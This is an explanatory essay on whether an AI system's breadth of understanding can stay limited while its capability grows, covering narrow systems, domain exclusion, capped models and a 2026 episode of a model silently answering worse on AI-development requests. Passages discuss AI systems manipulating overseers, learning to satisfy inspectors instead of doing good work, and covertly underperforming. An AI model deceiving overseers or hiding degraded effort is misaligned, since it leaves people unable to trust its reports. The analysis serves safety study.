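# Can an AI system's breadth of understanding be limited while its capability grows?

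## What it means to limit breadth but not capability

An AI system can be very good at one thing and understand almost nothing else. Chess programs have been like that for decades. Researchers in AI safety, the field concerned with keeping AI from causing serious harm, study whether the most powerful systems could be like that too. A system with no grasp of people, computer networks or its own workings would have fewer ways to do damage, either by itself or when someone misused it, and it might still do the job its makers wanted. Researchers disagree about whether such a system can be built, and how. Some would confine a system to a single field. Others would build general systems that lack knowledge of chosen subjects, or would rely on systems to restrain themselves. Sceptics reply that general capability cannot be divided in this way. It is still an assumption that the most capable systems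 can be limited in breadth without losing capability.

### Two different quantities

Capability is how well a system performs a given kind of task. Breadth of modelling, or width, is how much of the world and how many subjects a system can represent and predict. A system's world model is the part that predicts how the environment will change, including in response to actions.

Chess programs can have superhuman capability at chess with close to zero breadth of understanding. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, and later programs are far stronger than any human player. Such a program represents the pieces on 64 squares, whose turn it is, a few facts about castling and en passant captures, and the positions to which each legal move leads. Its predictions about these positions are excellent, but it has no representation of an opponent's temper, the electricity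 supply, or the fact that chess is a game people play.

A general language model, which learns by predicting text and then serves as an assistant, lies at the other end. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the technical document published with those models, reports Mythos 5's scores in areas including programming, mathematics, medicine, finance, law and laboratory biology. One set of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, produced all of these results. The model solved 95.5% of the software problems in a benchmark called SWE-bench Verified and answered 94.1% of a set of graduate-level science questions, but it scored 16.9% on the public part of a benchmark of legal work. Law is within the model's breadth, since it can read and discuss legal material, but its capability at hard legal assignments was modest.

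A narrow system is competent in one field, while a general system is competent in many and can take up new ones. Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, describe how the field moved from narrow systems, built to play games, forecast weather or predict how proteins fold, to general ones that improve on a wide range of tasks at once. They single out in-context learning, an ability that came with this change, in which a model picks up a new task from examples in its prompt. This makes a general system's breadth harder to determine than a chess program's, because it can change after training. A user who pastes in a textbook chapter may broaden the model's competence for the length of a conversation.

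### Three versions of the question

People who ask whether an AI system's breadth can stay limited while its capability grows may mean any of three kinds of system, and an answer for one may not hold for the others.

The simplest is a system that is narrow from the start, like the chess program. Its makers pick one field, gather data or build a simulator for it, and train the system on nothing else. Only they can set this limit, because the system doesn't exist yet when the choice is made. It remains uncertain how far such a system can go, and whether difficult work in one field eventually requires knowledge of others.

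Domain exclusion keeps one subject out of what an otherwise general system models. For example, developers might want an assistant that writes software, translates and explains medicine but has no working grasp of how to make a pathogen more lethal. They could try to achieve this through the training data. In principle, the system could also decline to model the subject. This would be self-limitation, a system's own choice not to gain some capability or model some subject. Dual-use knowledge, which serves both beneficial and harmful ends, makes either approach difficult. An attacker needs much of the same virology as a vaccine designer, so it is not obvious where the excluded subject stops.

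A capped system starts out like any general model and acquires a broad picture of the world, but from some point on its breadth stays fixed while its skill in chosen fields keeps rising. The cap would hold only if the effects of training in those fields stayed within them. When they spread, this is called transfer, a change in ability on one kind of task caused by training on another. If a model that practised mathematics for months also became better at persuading people, the cap would not have held. The makers could impose a cap by controlling what the model trains on next. A system with some say over its further training could impose one on itself, and then much would depend on whether the limit had reflective stability, meaning that the system would keep it if it could examine and rewrite itself.

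A capped system differs from the other two in what it has already learned when the limit takes effect. A cap imposed after a model has read most of the internet is probably too late to keep it from understanding people well enough to manipulate them.

### How a model is made, and where a limit could act

A language model begins as a large network of weights with random values. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict a huge body of text or other data. Software cuts the text into short pieces called tokens, and at each point the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. It is zero if the model was certain and right, and it grows without limit as that probability falls towards zero. An algorithm then shifts all the weights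 slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. Most of the model's breadth comes from this process, because the text ranges over chemistry, gossip, tax law and football, and the model can only keep lowering its penalty by getting better at predicting all of them.

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a smaller, chosen set of data. It can use the same arithmetic as the original training. Fine-tuning a predictor of internet text on questions with good answers turns it into something that answers questions, and including harmful requests followed by refusals teaches it to refuse such requests.

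In reinforcement learning, the model writes a whole answer or carries out a series of steps, a scoring procedure rates the result, and the algorithm makes highly rated behaviour more likely. The score can come from a second model fitted to human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers call all training after pretraining "post-training". Anthropic says Mythos 5 was pretrained on public, private and machine-generated data and then underwent substantial post-training.

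The three kinds of limit enter this process at different points. A system that is narrow from the start needs its limit before pretraining begins. Siddiqui and colleagues call the method for this data curation, which starts from a list of wanted abilities and collects only material that gives rise to them. Domain exclusion can be applied before, during or after training. Before training, data filtering removes material on a subject so that the model does not learn it. During training, gradient routing controls which data updates which parts of a network, so that knowledge gathers in chosen parts that the makers might later cut out. Afterwards, "unlearning" uses further training meant to erase a specified set of examples and preserve the rest. A cap, by definition, is applied only once a broad model exists, through the choice of fine-tuning data and of the tasks that earn reward.

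A company can also intervene after all training has ended, by adding filters that inspect requests to the model and its answers. Siddiqui and colleagues include such filters among their methods, and they recommend using several methods together because each can fail in its own way. Unlike the other methods, filters leave the model's weights unchanged, so they don't narrow what the model itself understands.

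### Bostrom's dilemma

Capability control means making a system safer by restricting what it can do or know, while motivation selection means shaping what it wants. The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew this distinction in *Superintelligence* (2014), and the EA Forum entry *Capability control method* still uses it. Stunting, which limits a system's faculties or its information, is the method of capability control on Bostrom's list that bears on breadth. A summary of the book's argument by IEET, a technology-ethics institute, gives slow hardware, reduced memory and restrictions on the kind of data the system receives as examples.

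Bostrom thought it would be hard to stunt a system by the right amount. A system stunted too much is just another piece of dull software, but one stunted too little may be clever enough to overcome its handicap, and could then do serious harm.

How much this proves depends on the kind of stunting. Slow hardware makes a system worse at everything, so its usefulness and danger rise and fall together, and there may be no speed at which it is both worth having and safe. Limiting its information could work better. If capability in a wanted field really is separate from breadth across unwanted ones, a developer could increase the first while keeping the second low, and would mostly avoid having to choose between usefulness and safety.

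Bostrom anticipated this reply but wasn't convinced. A system might, for example, receive only facts about peptide chemistry. As IEET reports his argument, a data set that looks narrow to humans may still imply a good deal about the rest of the world, or be relevant to other fields in ways nobody has noticed, and a sufficiently intelligent system might work out much else by pure deduction.

The point about hidden implications seems the most serious. Real scientific records include the names of organisms, units, dates and the quirks of instruments, all of which are clues to something outside chemistry. Pure deduction seems a weaker threat, because although it might yield a lot of mathematics, it is hard to see how it would yield the layout of a power grid or the habits of a particular official. The whole argument also concerns a superintelligence, a mind far beyond any human one, so it leaves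 open how much a merely very good system could reconstruct.

*Superintelligence 13*, a discussion guide to the same chapter, includes the further objection that stunting and related methods only stall a powerful system, since somebody less careful will build an unrestricted one that overtakes it. This objection is strong against slow hardware but weaker against a narrow system that is as good in its own field as any general rival, which is one reason it matters so much whether such a system is possible.

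### Lacking an ability and withholding it

A model that doesn't help with a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Siddiqui and colleagues call the first case removal and the second suppression, and they regard most current methods as suppression. Training a model on examples of refusals, or on human preferences, mainly changes what it does with its knowledge. An adversary who can fine-tune the model can often restore the suppressed ability. Unlearning is meant to remove the knowledge itself, but Siddiqui and colleagues cite several studies in which traces of the supposedly erased knowledge survived and later re-emerged.

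A model's breadth is reduced only when the model lacks an ability, not when a company withholds it from users. The company, anyone it trusts, and a thief who copies the weights can still use a withheld ability. If a model never learned virology, nobody can use it for virology without first teaching it the subject.

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are a clear case of withholding, because Anthropic released the same model weights in two configurations. Fable 5 went to the general public with classifiers (automatic detectors) that watch for topics such as cybersecurity and biology, while Mythos 5 went to a small number of vetted partners with the relevant safeguards lifted. When a classifier fires, an older and weaker model, at the time Claude Opus 4.8, can answer in place of Fable 5. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work, Mythos 5 scored 88.0% and Fable 5 scored 84.3%, with 20.9% of Fable's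 attempts falling back to Opus 4.8 partway through. Elsewhere the two hardly differed. More than 95% of Fable sessions involved no fallback, according to early company figures cited in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*. Anthropic also judged that a determined, highly sophisticated state could have a significant chance of reaching the model's unguarded biological abilities, for instance by stealing the weights.

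### The restriction on AI development

The same system card described another restriction, on requests about frontier language-model development, such as building pretraining pipelines, infrastructure for training across many machines, or specialised chips. Anthropic said it was concerned that its model would speed up other developers who might lack comparable safeguards. It changed the restriction within two days.

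The programmer Simon Willison (2026) preserved the 9 June wording on his blog. In these cases Fable 5 would keep answering, but less effectively, instead of handing over to another model, and the user would not be told. Anthropic named three methods. Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives. Steering vectors are added to the network's internal activity as it runs, to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of extra or selected weights and leaves most of the network unchanged. The company expected to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. It also expected minimal effect on the model's other behaviour, according to a further passage reproduced in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

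This went further than a filter because it altered the model as it ran. In the revised card, Anthropic describes it as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities" and reports that early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures. But the underlying model was no narrower, because its knowledge of chip design and training pipelines stayed in the weights. The interference applied only to requests that the company's detectors flagged.

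A researcher testing Fable 5 on these subjects would have measured less ability than the weights contained, with no sign that any was being withheld. That was a large part of the complaint. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reported critics' fears that academics could no longer benchmark the model properly. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert called a model that becomes less intelligent without notice "categorically misaligned".

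Anthropic kept the restriction but stopped hiding it. "We made the wrong tradeoff," it said in an apology that Willison quoted, and a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that flagged requests would now visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. The card's changelog for 11 June records the change. Users of the company's apps now see which model answered. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal with a reason, unless they have set up a fallback.

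The restriction outlasted the summer in that visible form. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a help page that also covers the successor Fable 5.1, lists distributed training infrastructure, accelerator design and some low-level chip programming among the tasks that may trigger a switch. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, still has a refusal category for frontier language models and warns that harmless machine-learning work can trigger it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 states that the two again share identical weights, and it mentions a "helpful-only" version with no safeguards. Jeremy Howard, another AI researcher, had objected in June, in a thread that Willison reposted, that Anthropic was denying others this use of its best model while keeping it for its own frontier research. Anthropic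 could do so only because the restriction had not removed the ability from the model.

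## The case for strong systems confined to one field

A company that trains a general model and withholds part of it still owns the whole model. Advocates of narrow systems would avoid this by never building the general model. They would build the strongest system they can for a single field and get wide usefulness by having many such systems. Some of them admit that this approach sacrifices some speed and convenience, but advocates think the added safety is worth it.

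### AlphaZero and AlphaFold

AlphaZero, which DeepMind presented in 2017, is one of the purest examples of a strong system confined to one field. Its programmers gave it the rules of chess, Go or shogi (Japanese chess) and no human games to study. A neural network uses the current and recent positions to estimate a probability for each move and who will win. The program uses these estimates to search ahead and choose moves, playing against itself until the game ends. Training then adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search preferred and the eventual winner, which makes the next games stronger. Within days AlphaZero could beat leading programs at all three games.

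AlphaZero's learning procedure is fairly general, since it worked for three games. But each game had its own trained network, and the chess network cannot play Go. AlphaZero also doesn't model its opponent. Its search assumes that the other side chooses moves as AlphaZero would, so it cannot exploit a particular player's dislike of endgames. It can play well without such knowledge because the rules of the game perfectly simulate everything that matters to the result, and few fields outside games have a simulator like that.

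In 2024, Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs published AlphaFold 3, a program that predicts the three-dimensional structure of proteins. A user enters a protein's amino acid sequence and can add DNA, RNA or small molecules that might bind to it. The program looks up related proteins from other organisms, because two positions in the chain that tend to mutate together across species probably touch in the folded protein. It then starts from randomly placed atoms, refines their positions step by step into a structure, and estimates how reliable each part is.

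AlphaFold 3 predicts a static shape. It doesn't model how a protein moves or the path by which it folded, and it has no representation of a patient or a disease. A toxin's sequence and a digestive enzyme's sequence are the same kind of input to it. Its data are more connected to the outside world than a chess position is, because the related sequences are a by-product of evolution. Bostrom's worry about hidden implications therefore applies in principle, though it would take a very long chain of inference to get from correlated mutations to anything about human beings.

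Narrow systems can also require little computation. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) estimates that AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, a general language model from 2023.

### Broad capability from many services

Hardly anyone doubts that narrow systems can be excellent, but it is much less clear that they could replace a general one. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) argued that they could do so together, in an arrangement he called comprehensive AI services. A service is a bounded task that a system performs on request, such as translating a text or designing a machine part. Developers combine narrow services into wider ones, and some services only coordinate others. One service is developing new services, so the collection can respond to needs that no existing service meets. Drexler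 thinks the collection could reach superintelligent performance across nearly all tasks without containing a general agent, meaning a single system that pursues its own goals across many fields.

Much of this depends on keeping the development of systems separate from their use. Drexler points out that engineers normally work this way, unlike in the familiar story of runaway AI, where a system rewrites itself and grows more powerful. Research tools propose and test designs, training turns a design into a finished system, and the finished system is then put to use. A translation program doesn't need the machinery that built it. Developers can still collect experience from all the deployed copies, as makers of self-driving cars do, and train a better version centrally. They can test that version thoroughly before release because it won't change in use. AI might speed up AI research enormously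 under this arrangement, but the improvement would happen across a laboratory's tools and not inside a product.

Drexler also expects harder optimisation for a bounded task to make a system narrower and less dangerous, rather than broader and more dangerous, provided that training penalises the use of computing resources. A racing car can't carry a busload of passengers, because its designers removed everything that didn't make it faster. Similarly, a translation system that could also plan routes for vehicles would be using resources on an ability that didn't improve its translations, and training under a tight resource limit would remove that ability. This seems right where the unwanted ability can be separated from the wanted one. If translation and planning use the same internal machinery, removing the ability to plan would save no resources.

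Drexler's favourite example, a superb AI translator, also shows that a system with a bounded task can still have broad understanding. He says it would benefit from deep knowledge of psychology, history, chemistry and engineering, but considers it safe because all of that knowledge would go into turning one text into another. However, a thief who copied the system might be able to retrain it for other purposes. The service that develops new services would need even broader understanding, since it would have to model human concerns and interpret requests. So the services model gives more support to the claim that great capability needn't come as a single agent than to the claim that breadth can stay low.

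### Starting from an almost empty learner

An earlier proposal, Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), deals with breadth more directly. Drexler imagined an emergency in which AI systems can already build better AI systems, nobody understands their contents or knows how to control them, and commercial pressure ensures that people will use them. He suggested having such a system build the smallest system that can still learn anything. MDL stands for minimum description length, a measure of how compactly one can specify something, in this case an AI system.

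The procedure has a builder, an object to rewrite, and a measure of improvement:

Improve(initial AI, initial AI, minimum description length) → distilled AI

Drexler's measure for this step is compactness, provided the product still passes tests of how well it learns from a range of curricula. If the measure were intelligence, repeating the step would produce the runaway growth that people fear. Selecting for compactness would remove vocabulary, along with most of biology and history, because they take up a lot of space and are easy to teach again later. What remained would be closer to logic, mathematics and general methods of learning. Plans aimed at the outside world should disappear too, since a specific plan needs specific facts.

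Developers would then make copies of the empty learner and teach each copy one specialty, controlling and auditing all the information it receives. Drexler calls this knowledge metering. A second distillation could remove whatever the specialty doesn't require, including the ability to learn. Restarting the specialist from a stored copy before each task would stop it from accumulating information from the tasks. One of his examples is a system that designs hypersonic aircraft. It is superhuman at the combined structural, thermal and aerodynamic problems but has no knowledge of language or politics. A separate component would talk to the human engineers and convert their wishes into physical specifications. Other components would generate designs, test them in simulation and keep the good ones in a catalogue.

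This design is theoretical, and it presupposes a system that can do the distilling. Drexler admits that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system might infer from samples of informal knowledge about the world. His starting point in 2015 was that machine learning already separated learning from knowledge, because the algorithm was compact and the knowledge came from the data. Later developments have made this less secure. It is still true of training algorithms, but a language model's ability to learn in context comes from pretraining on broad text and is stored in the same weights as the facts. His counterexample is the human infant, which can learn any language but starts out knowing no words. Infants show that a learner can exist with almost no knowledge, but not that anyone could extract one from a model that already has a lot of it.

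### When the parts add up to an agent

If the services are good enough, the collection might behave like one general agent and bring back the dangers the design was meant to avoid. Drexler himself wrote in 2015 that safe components can make a risky whole, and that a combination of specialists could have "emergent and effectively unconstrained superintelligent capabilities". He also saw no sharp border between circuit design and strategic planning, because the reasoning that finds means to an end runs continuously from one to the other.

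By 2019 Drexler had a fuller answer. He argues that a group of intelligent systems isn't equivalent to one agent, because each system can have its own bounded objective, and these objectives need not add up to a goal about the future of the world. Developers also decide how the parts connect, and a component cannot pass on information it never had, however cryptic its messages to the others. Since each service has a known function, people can monitor which ones a task calls upon. A system that organises food production would be expected to use food delivery services, but a request to a virology service would stand out.

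Aguirre also favours composite systems, in which humans can follow what passes between the parts and only the whole is both general and highly capable. These would be safer than one opaque model, but their safety depends on people keeping to the design. A customer who wanted less work could put a single planner in charge of all the services and give it a standing goal, and separating the parts would then add very little safety. Drexler himself lists the conditions for avoiding emergent agent-like behaviour as a topic for further study.

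### Autonomy, generality and intelligence

Aguirre begins his own argument with the term AGI, usually short for artificial general intelligence. He takes the letters to stand for autonomy (independence of action), generality (breadth of scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). In March 2025 he argued that only humans combined high levels of all three, and that the most acute risks would come from machines that did so too.

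Aguirre still urges caution about systems with two of the three properties. They are more useful than systems with only one but carry higher risk, and he says they "will require major efforts to manage". Examples are a self-driving car, which is autonomous but narrow, and a brilliant general system that only answers questions. He finds systems that are strong in only one respect the least problematic, such as a bot that bids in auctions (autonomous), a small language model (general) or AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program (intelligent).

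The properties also tend to rise together. Aguirre warns that it may be hard to build an extremely general and capable system that can't easily be made autonomous. Generality therefore seems the best of the three to leave out. Ordinary software can turn a language model into an agent by carrying out its answers as actions and feeding back the results, but such software would not give AlphaFold an understanding of politics.

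It is harder to say how much people would lose by staying with narrow tools. Aguirre thinks they would lose surprisingly little, because the world already has nuclear physicists and medical researchers, who need powerful instruments more than replacements. He grants that cures would come more slowly, which he considers a real loss. He also notes that driving seems like a narrow task but takes extensive knowledge of the world to do reliably enough. He suggests, among other options, using half of a fixed amount of computing for general pretraining and the other half for a few fields, which would give superhuman skill in those fields on top of near-human general intelligence. Although capped, such a system would still understand people quite well.

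Narrowness doesn't make every system safe. Transformer's *AI doesn’t need to be general to be dangerous* gives the example of an expert who wants to create a new weapon and needs only a model with powerful biological capabilities, whether or not it can also write poetry. Advocates of narrow AI can accept this, because their claim is mainly about losing control of AI, a risk that Transformer agrees depends on general systems. Aguirre, for example, would regulate an expert virology system more strictly even if it were narrow and passive. Narrowness also helps prevent misuse, because a developer of a weather or materials system has no virology knowledge to guard, and a regulator could concentrate on the few systems in hazardous fields. It helps less inside those fields, where much of the knowledge is dual-use.

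### Specialists as better performers

The newest argument for specialisation comes from Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), a group that includes Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of modern neural networks. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, they recommend it because they think specialists will perform better, and safety plays almost no part in their case. They begin by claiming that even humans are not general. Magnus Carlsen may be the greatest chess player in history, they argue, but he is bad at chess compared with an ordinary chess program, and we fail to notice because other humans are worse.

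Goldfeder and colleagues argue that if a system has to divide a finite amount of energy among an unlimited number of tasks, the share for each task approaches zero. They also cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. According to the theorem, no optimisation method does better than any other when averaged over all possible problems, so a method can outperform others only by suiting the problems it is used on. Another part of their argument is negative transfer, in which training on one task makes a network worse at another because the two compete for the same weights. Their main practical example is AlphaFold, and they doubt that a machine built to fold both proteins and laundry would match a specialist at either task.

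The theorem supports the argument by Goldfeder and colleagues less than they suggest. It averages over every conceivable problem, and almost all of those have no pattern to learn, whereas real subjects share language, arithmetic, and cause and effect. Goldfeder and colleagues concede that training on several tasks can help when the tasks have a common structure. Mythos 5 is some evidence that breadth and strength can go together, but it doesn't show whether a specialist with the same budget would have done better. Experiments on training narrow models provide more direct evidence on that question than the theorem does.

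Even if Goldfeder and colleagues are right about performance, the systems they want might not be narrow in the sense that matters for safety. They count a large model as specialised if it routes each input to a specialised subset of its weights, but the whole model is still as broad as before. Their goal, "superhuman adaptable intelligence", is a system that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and at useful tasks that humans can't. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. To build it, they favour learning generic knowledge from unlabelled data and building world models for planning. Their argument supports specialised skills, and perhaps specialised products, but the system that acquires those skills could learn to work in almost any field.

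### Competition from agents and general systems

Even if narrow systems work well, they may still lose to rivals with fewer restrictions. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argues that AI systems which only give advice will lose to systems which act, partly for economic reasons. If a human supervisor accounts for half of the delay in a trading decision, improving the software can at most double the speed of the process. Similarly, in chess, a human and a program together could for some years beat a program alone, but from about 2007 the human increasingly introduced mistakes.

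The other reason is that acting helps a system learn. An agent can choose which data to study, how long to think about a hard case and which experiment to try next. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* gives the example of AlphaGo, which became about as good as a professional by imitating human games but became superhuman only by playing against itself. *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, adds that AI companies make their systems more agentic because users want it, and that training for effectiveness tends to produce agent-like behaviour anyway.

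Most of this concerns autonomy, and a system can be autonomous without being broad. AlphaGo learned by acting, but only on a Go board. The argument in *Tools want to become agents* also applies much more strongly to a general adviser than to a narrow one. A tool asked for the best plan should consider every resource its controller has, including the tool itself, so the best plan may be to let it act. To reach that conclusion, the tool must represent itself, its controller and the world in which the plan will unfold, and a protein model represents none of these. Gwern's case does bear on breadth when the useful actions include searching the internet and choosing new data, because a system that did so freely would probably not stay narrow for long.

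General systems have a commercial advantage because a company that builds one can sell it in many markets. Drexler replies that customers want services, and that a collection of services that can develop new ones would already supply whatever a general agent could. So far, however, the leading AI companies sell general models that increasingly work as agents.

Aguirre doesn't expect the market to reverse this on its own. He wants governments to impose strict liability, which makes developers responsible for harm without proof of fault, on systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. Developers could earn an exemption by showing that their systems are narrow, weak or passive. He would also limit computation by law, initially to 10²⁷ arithmetic operations in total for any model's output and 10²⁰ per second while the model runs. If these rules held, specialised systems would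 be the more practical choice for companies as well as the safer one. But Aguirre expects the computation limits to become harder to maintain as hardware gets cheaper, and possibly less relevant as algorithms improve.

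## The case for general systems that leave out chosen subjects

Drexler's specialists and Aguirre's narrow tools would know little beyond their own fields. Domain exclusion is less drastic because it leaves out only chosen subjects, and most of the early writing on it is about excluding one subject, minds. A system might be superb at physics, chemistry and engineering but barely understand human beings. It could design a better battery but would be bad at persuading an engineer to give it internet access.

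### The behaviorist genie

Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to work on AI safety, called such a system a "behaviorist genie". *Behaviorist genie*, a page on Arbital, a website that Yudkowsky and others used to explain such ideas, defines it as a system that doesn't model minds in more detail than some approved class of models allows. It is therefore allowed a crude model of people, such as one that predicts when they will be on the roads. "Genie" is Bostrom's term for a powerful system that carries out orders of limited scope rather than pursuing long-term goals on its own. The behaviourists were psychologists, such as B. F. Skinner, who studied what people did without discussing what went on in their heads.

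The restriction would help against several dangers. A system that can't model its programmers' beliefs would have difficulty deceiving or manipulating them. It also wouldn't simulate people in so much detail that the simulations were persons it could mistreat, a danger that Yudkowsky calls mindcrime. If the restriction extended to the system's own mind, the system would have more trouble redesigning itself to be smarter. The restriction would also prevent the system from modelling distant, hostile superintelligences. The worry is presumably that a system that reasoned about such a mind in detail might be influenced by threats it imagined that mind making.

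This restriction alone would not make a system safe, because most of the other problems would remain, including corrigibility (getting a system to let people correct it or shut it down). But it might make those problems significantly easier, and the genie could still change the world's situation, perhaps even by inventing nanotechnology. Arbital lists the restriction among the few known ones that might offer both real safety and that much power. It also calls the restriction very severe, because a system that doesn't understand minds or itself can't help much with research on how to convey human values to a machine.

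### Two ways to build it

In one design, the system's internal structure is clean enough that it can detect when a modelling problem is about to become a problem about minds. It then switches to one of the approved models. For example, a system forecasting the price of copper might detect that it had begun to model a particular mine owner's thoughts, and switch to a simple statistical rule about mine owners. Such a system could even rewrite itself, if each new version kept the restriction.

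These requirements are hard to meet. The system needs a "nonperson predicate", a test that passes only computations that are certainly not people. The test must have no loopholes, yet it must pass enough harmless computations for the system to think about the rest of the world. A similar test must screen every change the system makes to itself. The programmers must also find a class of models of humans that is useful but clearly not sapient. They may also have to make an exception for themselves, so that the system can understand some of their intentions without learning how to manipulate them.

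The hardest part may be building an alarm that reliably goes off whenever the system models a human. The alarm has to cover anything that humans partly affect, which on Earth includes prices, rivers and the climate. Excluding alien civilisations looks easy by comparison. Nobody has observed one, so leaving them out shouldn't create gaps in the system's understanding of other subjects.

The alternative is a system that is built from algorithms its makers understand, doesn't improve itself, and gets its power from, say, a very large cluster of computers. People watch what it is working on and approve each new subject. If they never approve the manipulation of programmers, that may achieve most of what the exclusion is for. But the monitoring could overwhelm them if, for example, the system tried to open a new area of human modelling every second and they had to check each one.

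A system that can't change how it thinks may still change its surroundings. Arbital's *Known-algorithm non-self-improving agent* gives the example of humans, who can't rewire their brains to do arithmetic differently and so invented calculators. A system that would predict better with a model of people might likewise write a separate program that contains one. Large language models only partly fit this design. Engineers know the algorithm that trains them but understand few of the algorithms that training produces inside the network, and nobody approves each subject that a model learns from internet text.

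### The basement and the number 333

*Epistemic exclusion* (Yudkowsky, 2015) describes the problem more generally. An epistemic exclusion is a limit that stops an AI system from modeling some part of physical or mathematical reality, or restricts it to models that can't reach the best possible accuracy. If the exclusion were reflectively stable, the system would also not want to model that part, which is a separate problem. At the time, Yudkowsky knew of nobody who had investigated how to create one.

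He asked how anyone could make a system that predicts the rest of the world superbly but has neither knowledge of your basement's contents nor any wish for it. The trouble is that most facts are connected to many others. Suppose that you buy lamps and fertiliser, your electricity bill triples, and the snow beside the house melts early. Someone who was free to think about the basement would guess that you were growing plants there, and would use that guess to predict next month's bill. Write *b* for a possible state of the basement, *x* for what the system has observed so far, and *y* for something outside the basement that it has to predict. Then

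P(y | x) = Σ_b P(y | b, x) · P(b | x)

where the sum runs over all possible states of the basement. The last factor is a belief about the basement, which is what the exclusion forbids. But a system rewarded for accuracy about the rest of the world gets its reward for the left-hand side alone. If two sets of observations point to different basements, and therefore to different bills, the system must end up in a different internal state after each of them, or it will predict at least one bill badly. Training will therefore favour some internal quantity that rises and falls with the evidence for plants, even if it looks like a fact about the electricity meter. Yudkowsky expected many naive solutions to end like this, with something that wasn't technically a model of the basement but played the same role. A penalty on recognisable models of the basement wouldn't remove the incentive, because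 training could still find versions of the quantity that the penalty failed to recognise.

His other example is a really good mathematician who must never know or care whether 333 is a prime number. It isn't, since 333 is 3 × 111, but hiding this means hiding every way to work it out. The digits of 333 add up to 9, and any number whose digits add up to a multiple of nine is divisible by nine. The mathematician would have to forget this rule, which is used to check sums by casting out nines, or ignore it whenever 333 came up. Somebody might ask for the product of 3 and (100 + 10 + 1), and the answer would reveal that 333 isn't prime. Each repair makes the mathematician worse at ordinary arithmetic or adds an exception, and a list of exceptions that all involve 333 would be a strong hint.

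In practice an exclusion can be looser than this. Yudkowsky points out that an imperfect exclusion may be good enough, because there is normally a practical reason for having one. Nobody needs a system with maximum accuracy about everything except people and zero accuracy about them. A railway-planning system has to account for trains filling up at eight in the morning, but this helps it only a little in predicting which argument would persuade a particular inspector. The basement argument implies that a system under pressure to be accurate will recover whatever its task depends on. An exclusion should therefore be easiest to maintain where the task depends least on the excluded subject. This suggests that it will be hard to remove dual-use knowledge, such as virology, from models that are meant to help with vaccines.

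### Independent audits

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant (2019) argue that leaving out the subject of people might also make a system's work easier to check. They imagine an advanced AI system meant to design the mass transit network for a new city. Its makers first run it on invented cities, some quite outlandish, and it produces reasonable-looking designs supported by arguments and statistics. The makers must then decide whether to trust it with the real city.

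Kumar and Garrabrant think that how far inspectors can trust a design that looks good to them should depend on whether the system that produced it models humans. If it doesn't, the design probably looks good because it is good. If it does, the system may have learned partly to produce whatever inspectors approve of, and they can't correct for this because their approval is the only measure they have.

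An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose half of a system's designs are good, and inspectors approve all of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Out of 100 designs they approve 55, of which 50, or 91%, are good. Now suppose the system has learned what inspectors like, so 80% of its bad designs also pass. The inspectors approve 90 designs, and only 56% of those are good, even though they are just as careful as before. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to an exam, where a high mark is weaker evidence of knowledge if the student studied only past papers instead of the material.

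Even without human models, the audit isn't fully independent. When inspectors reject a design, the developers will alter the system and try again, and after enough rounds they may select a system whose mistakes inspectors don't notice. Kumar and Garrabrant consider this pressure weaker because it acts only between versions of the system, not while a version is working out its answer. Inspectors must also be able to understand the design, and a system that knows nothing about people will probably be bad at explaining it to them.

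### The risk from bugs

Developers make ordinary mistakes as well. Even if they had a complete theory of safe AI, the first system they built would probably differ a little from the plan, so versions with small errors need to be safe too. In one toy example, a developer gets a plus or minus sign wrong in the system's goal. A puzzle solver would then avoid solving puzzles, while a system that accurately represents what people want would pursue what they want least.

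The same reasoning applies to manipulation, because a system with a good psychological model of its overseers can work out which mistakes they will make and which loopholes they will overlook. Kumar and Garrabrant argue that a system with accurate models of people is close in design to one that manipulates them, so a small error could turn one into the other. If a system correctly cared about human values, outsiders might also exploit it by threatening the things it cared about. Kumar and Garrabrant share Yudkowsky's concern about mindcrime and add that a system built to predict people might come to contain human-like agents with aims of their own, though they think this increases the risk only slightly.

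### What a system loses by not modelling people

Kumar and Garrabrant concede four difficulties. It isn't obvious how to put such a system to good use. It might prove theorems or manufacture objects atom by atom, but giving people those powers doesn't by itself produce a future that anyone wants. Tasks, even abstract puzzles, also contain some information about the people who set them. Their own example, a transit network, serves human passengers, so it needs at least a rough model of how people travel. For that example, the audit argument supports a thinner model of humans rather than none.

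The other two difficulties concern competition with systems that do model people. First, people who write down a goal usually leave out something they care about, so many developers prefer a machine that infers what they meant. Nobody has a clear idea how to automate that inference without modelling humans. Second, some of the skills people want to automate are human skills, which may contain a lot of information about human preferences that is hard to separate out.

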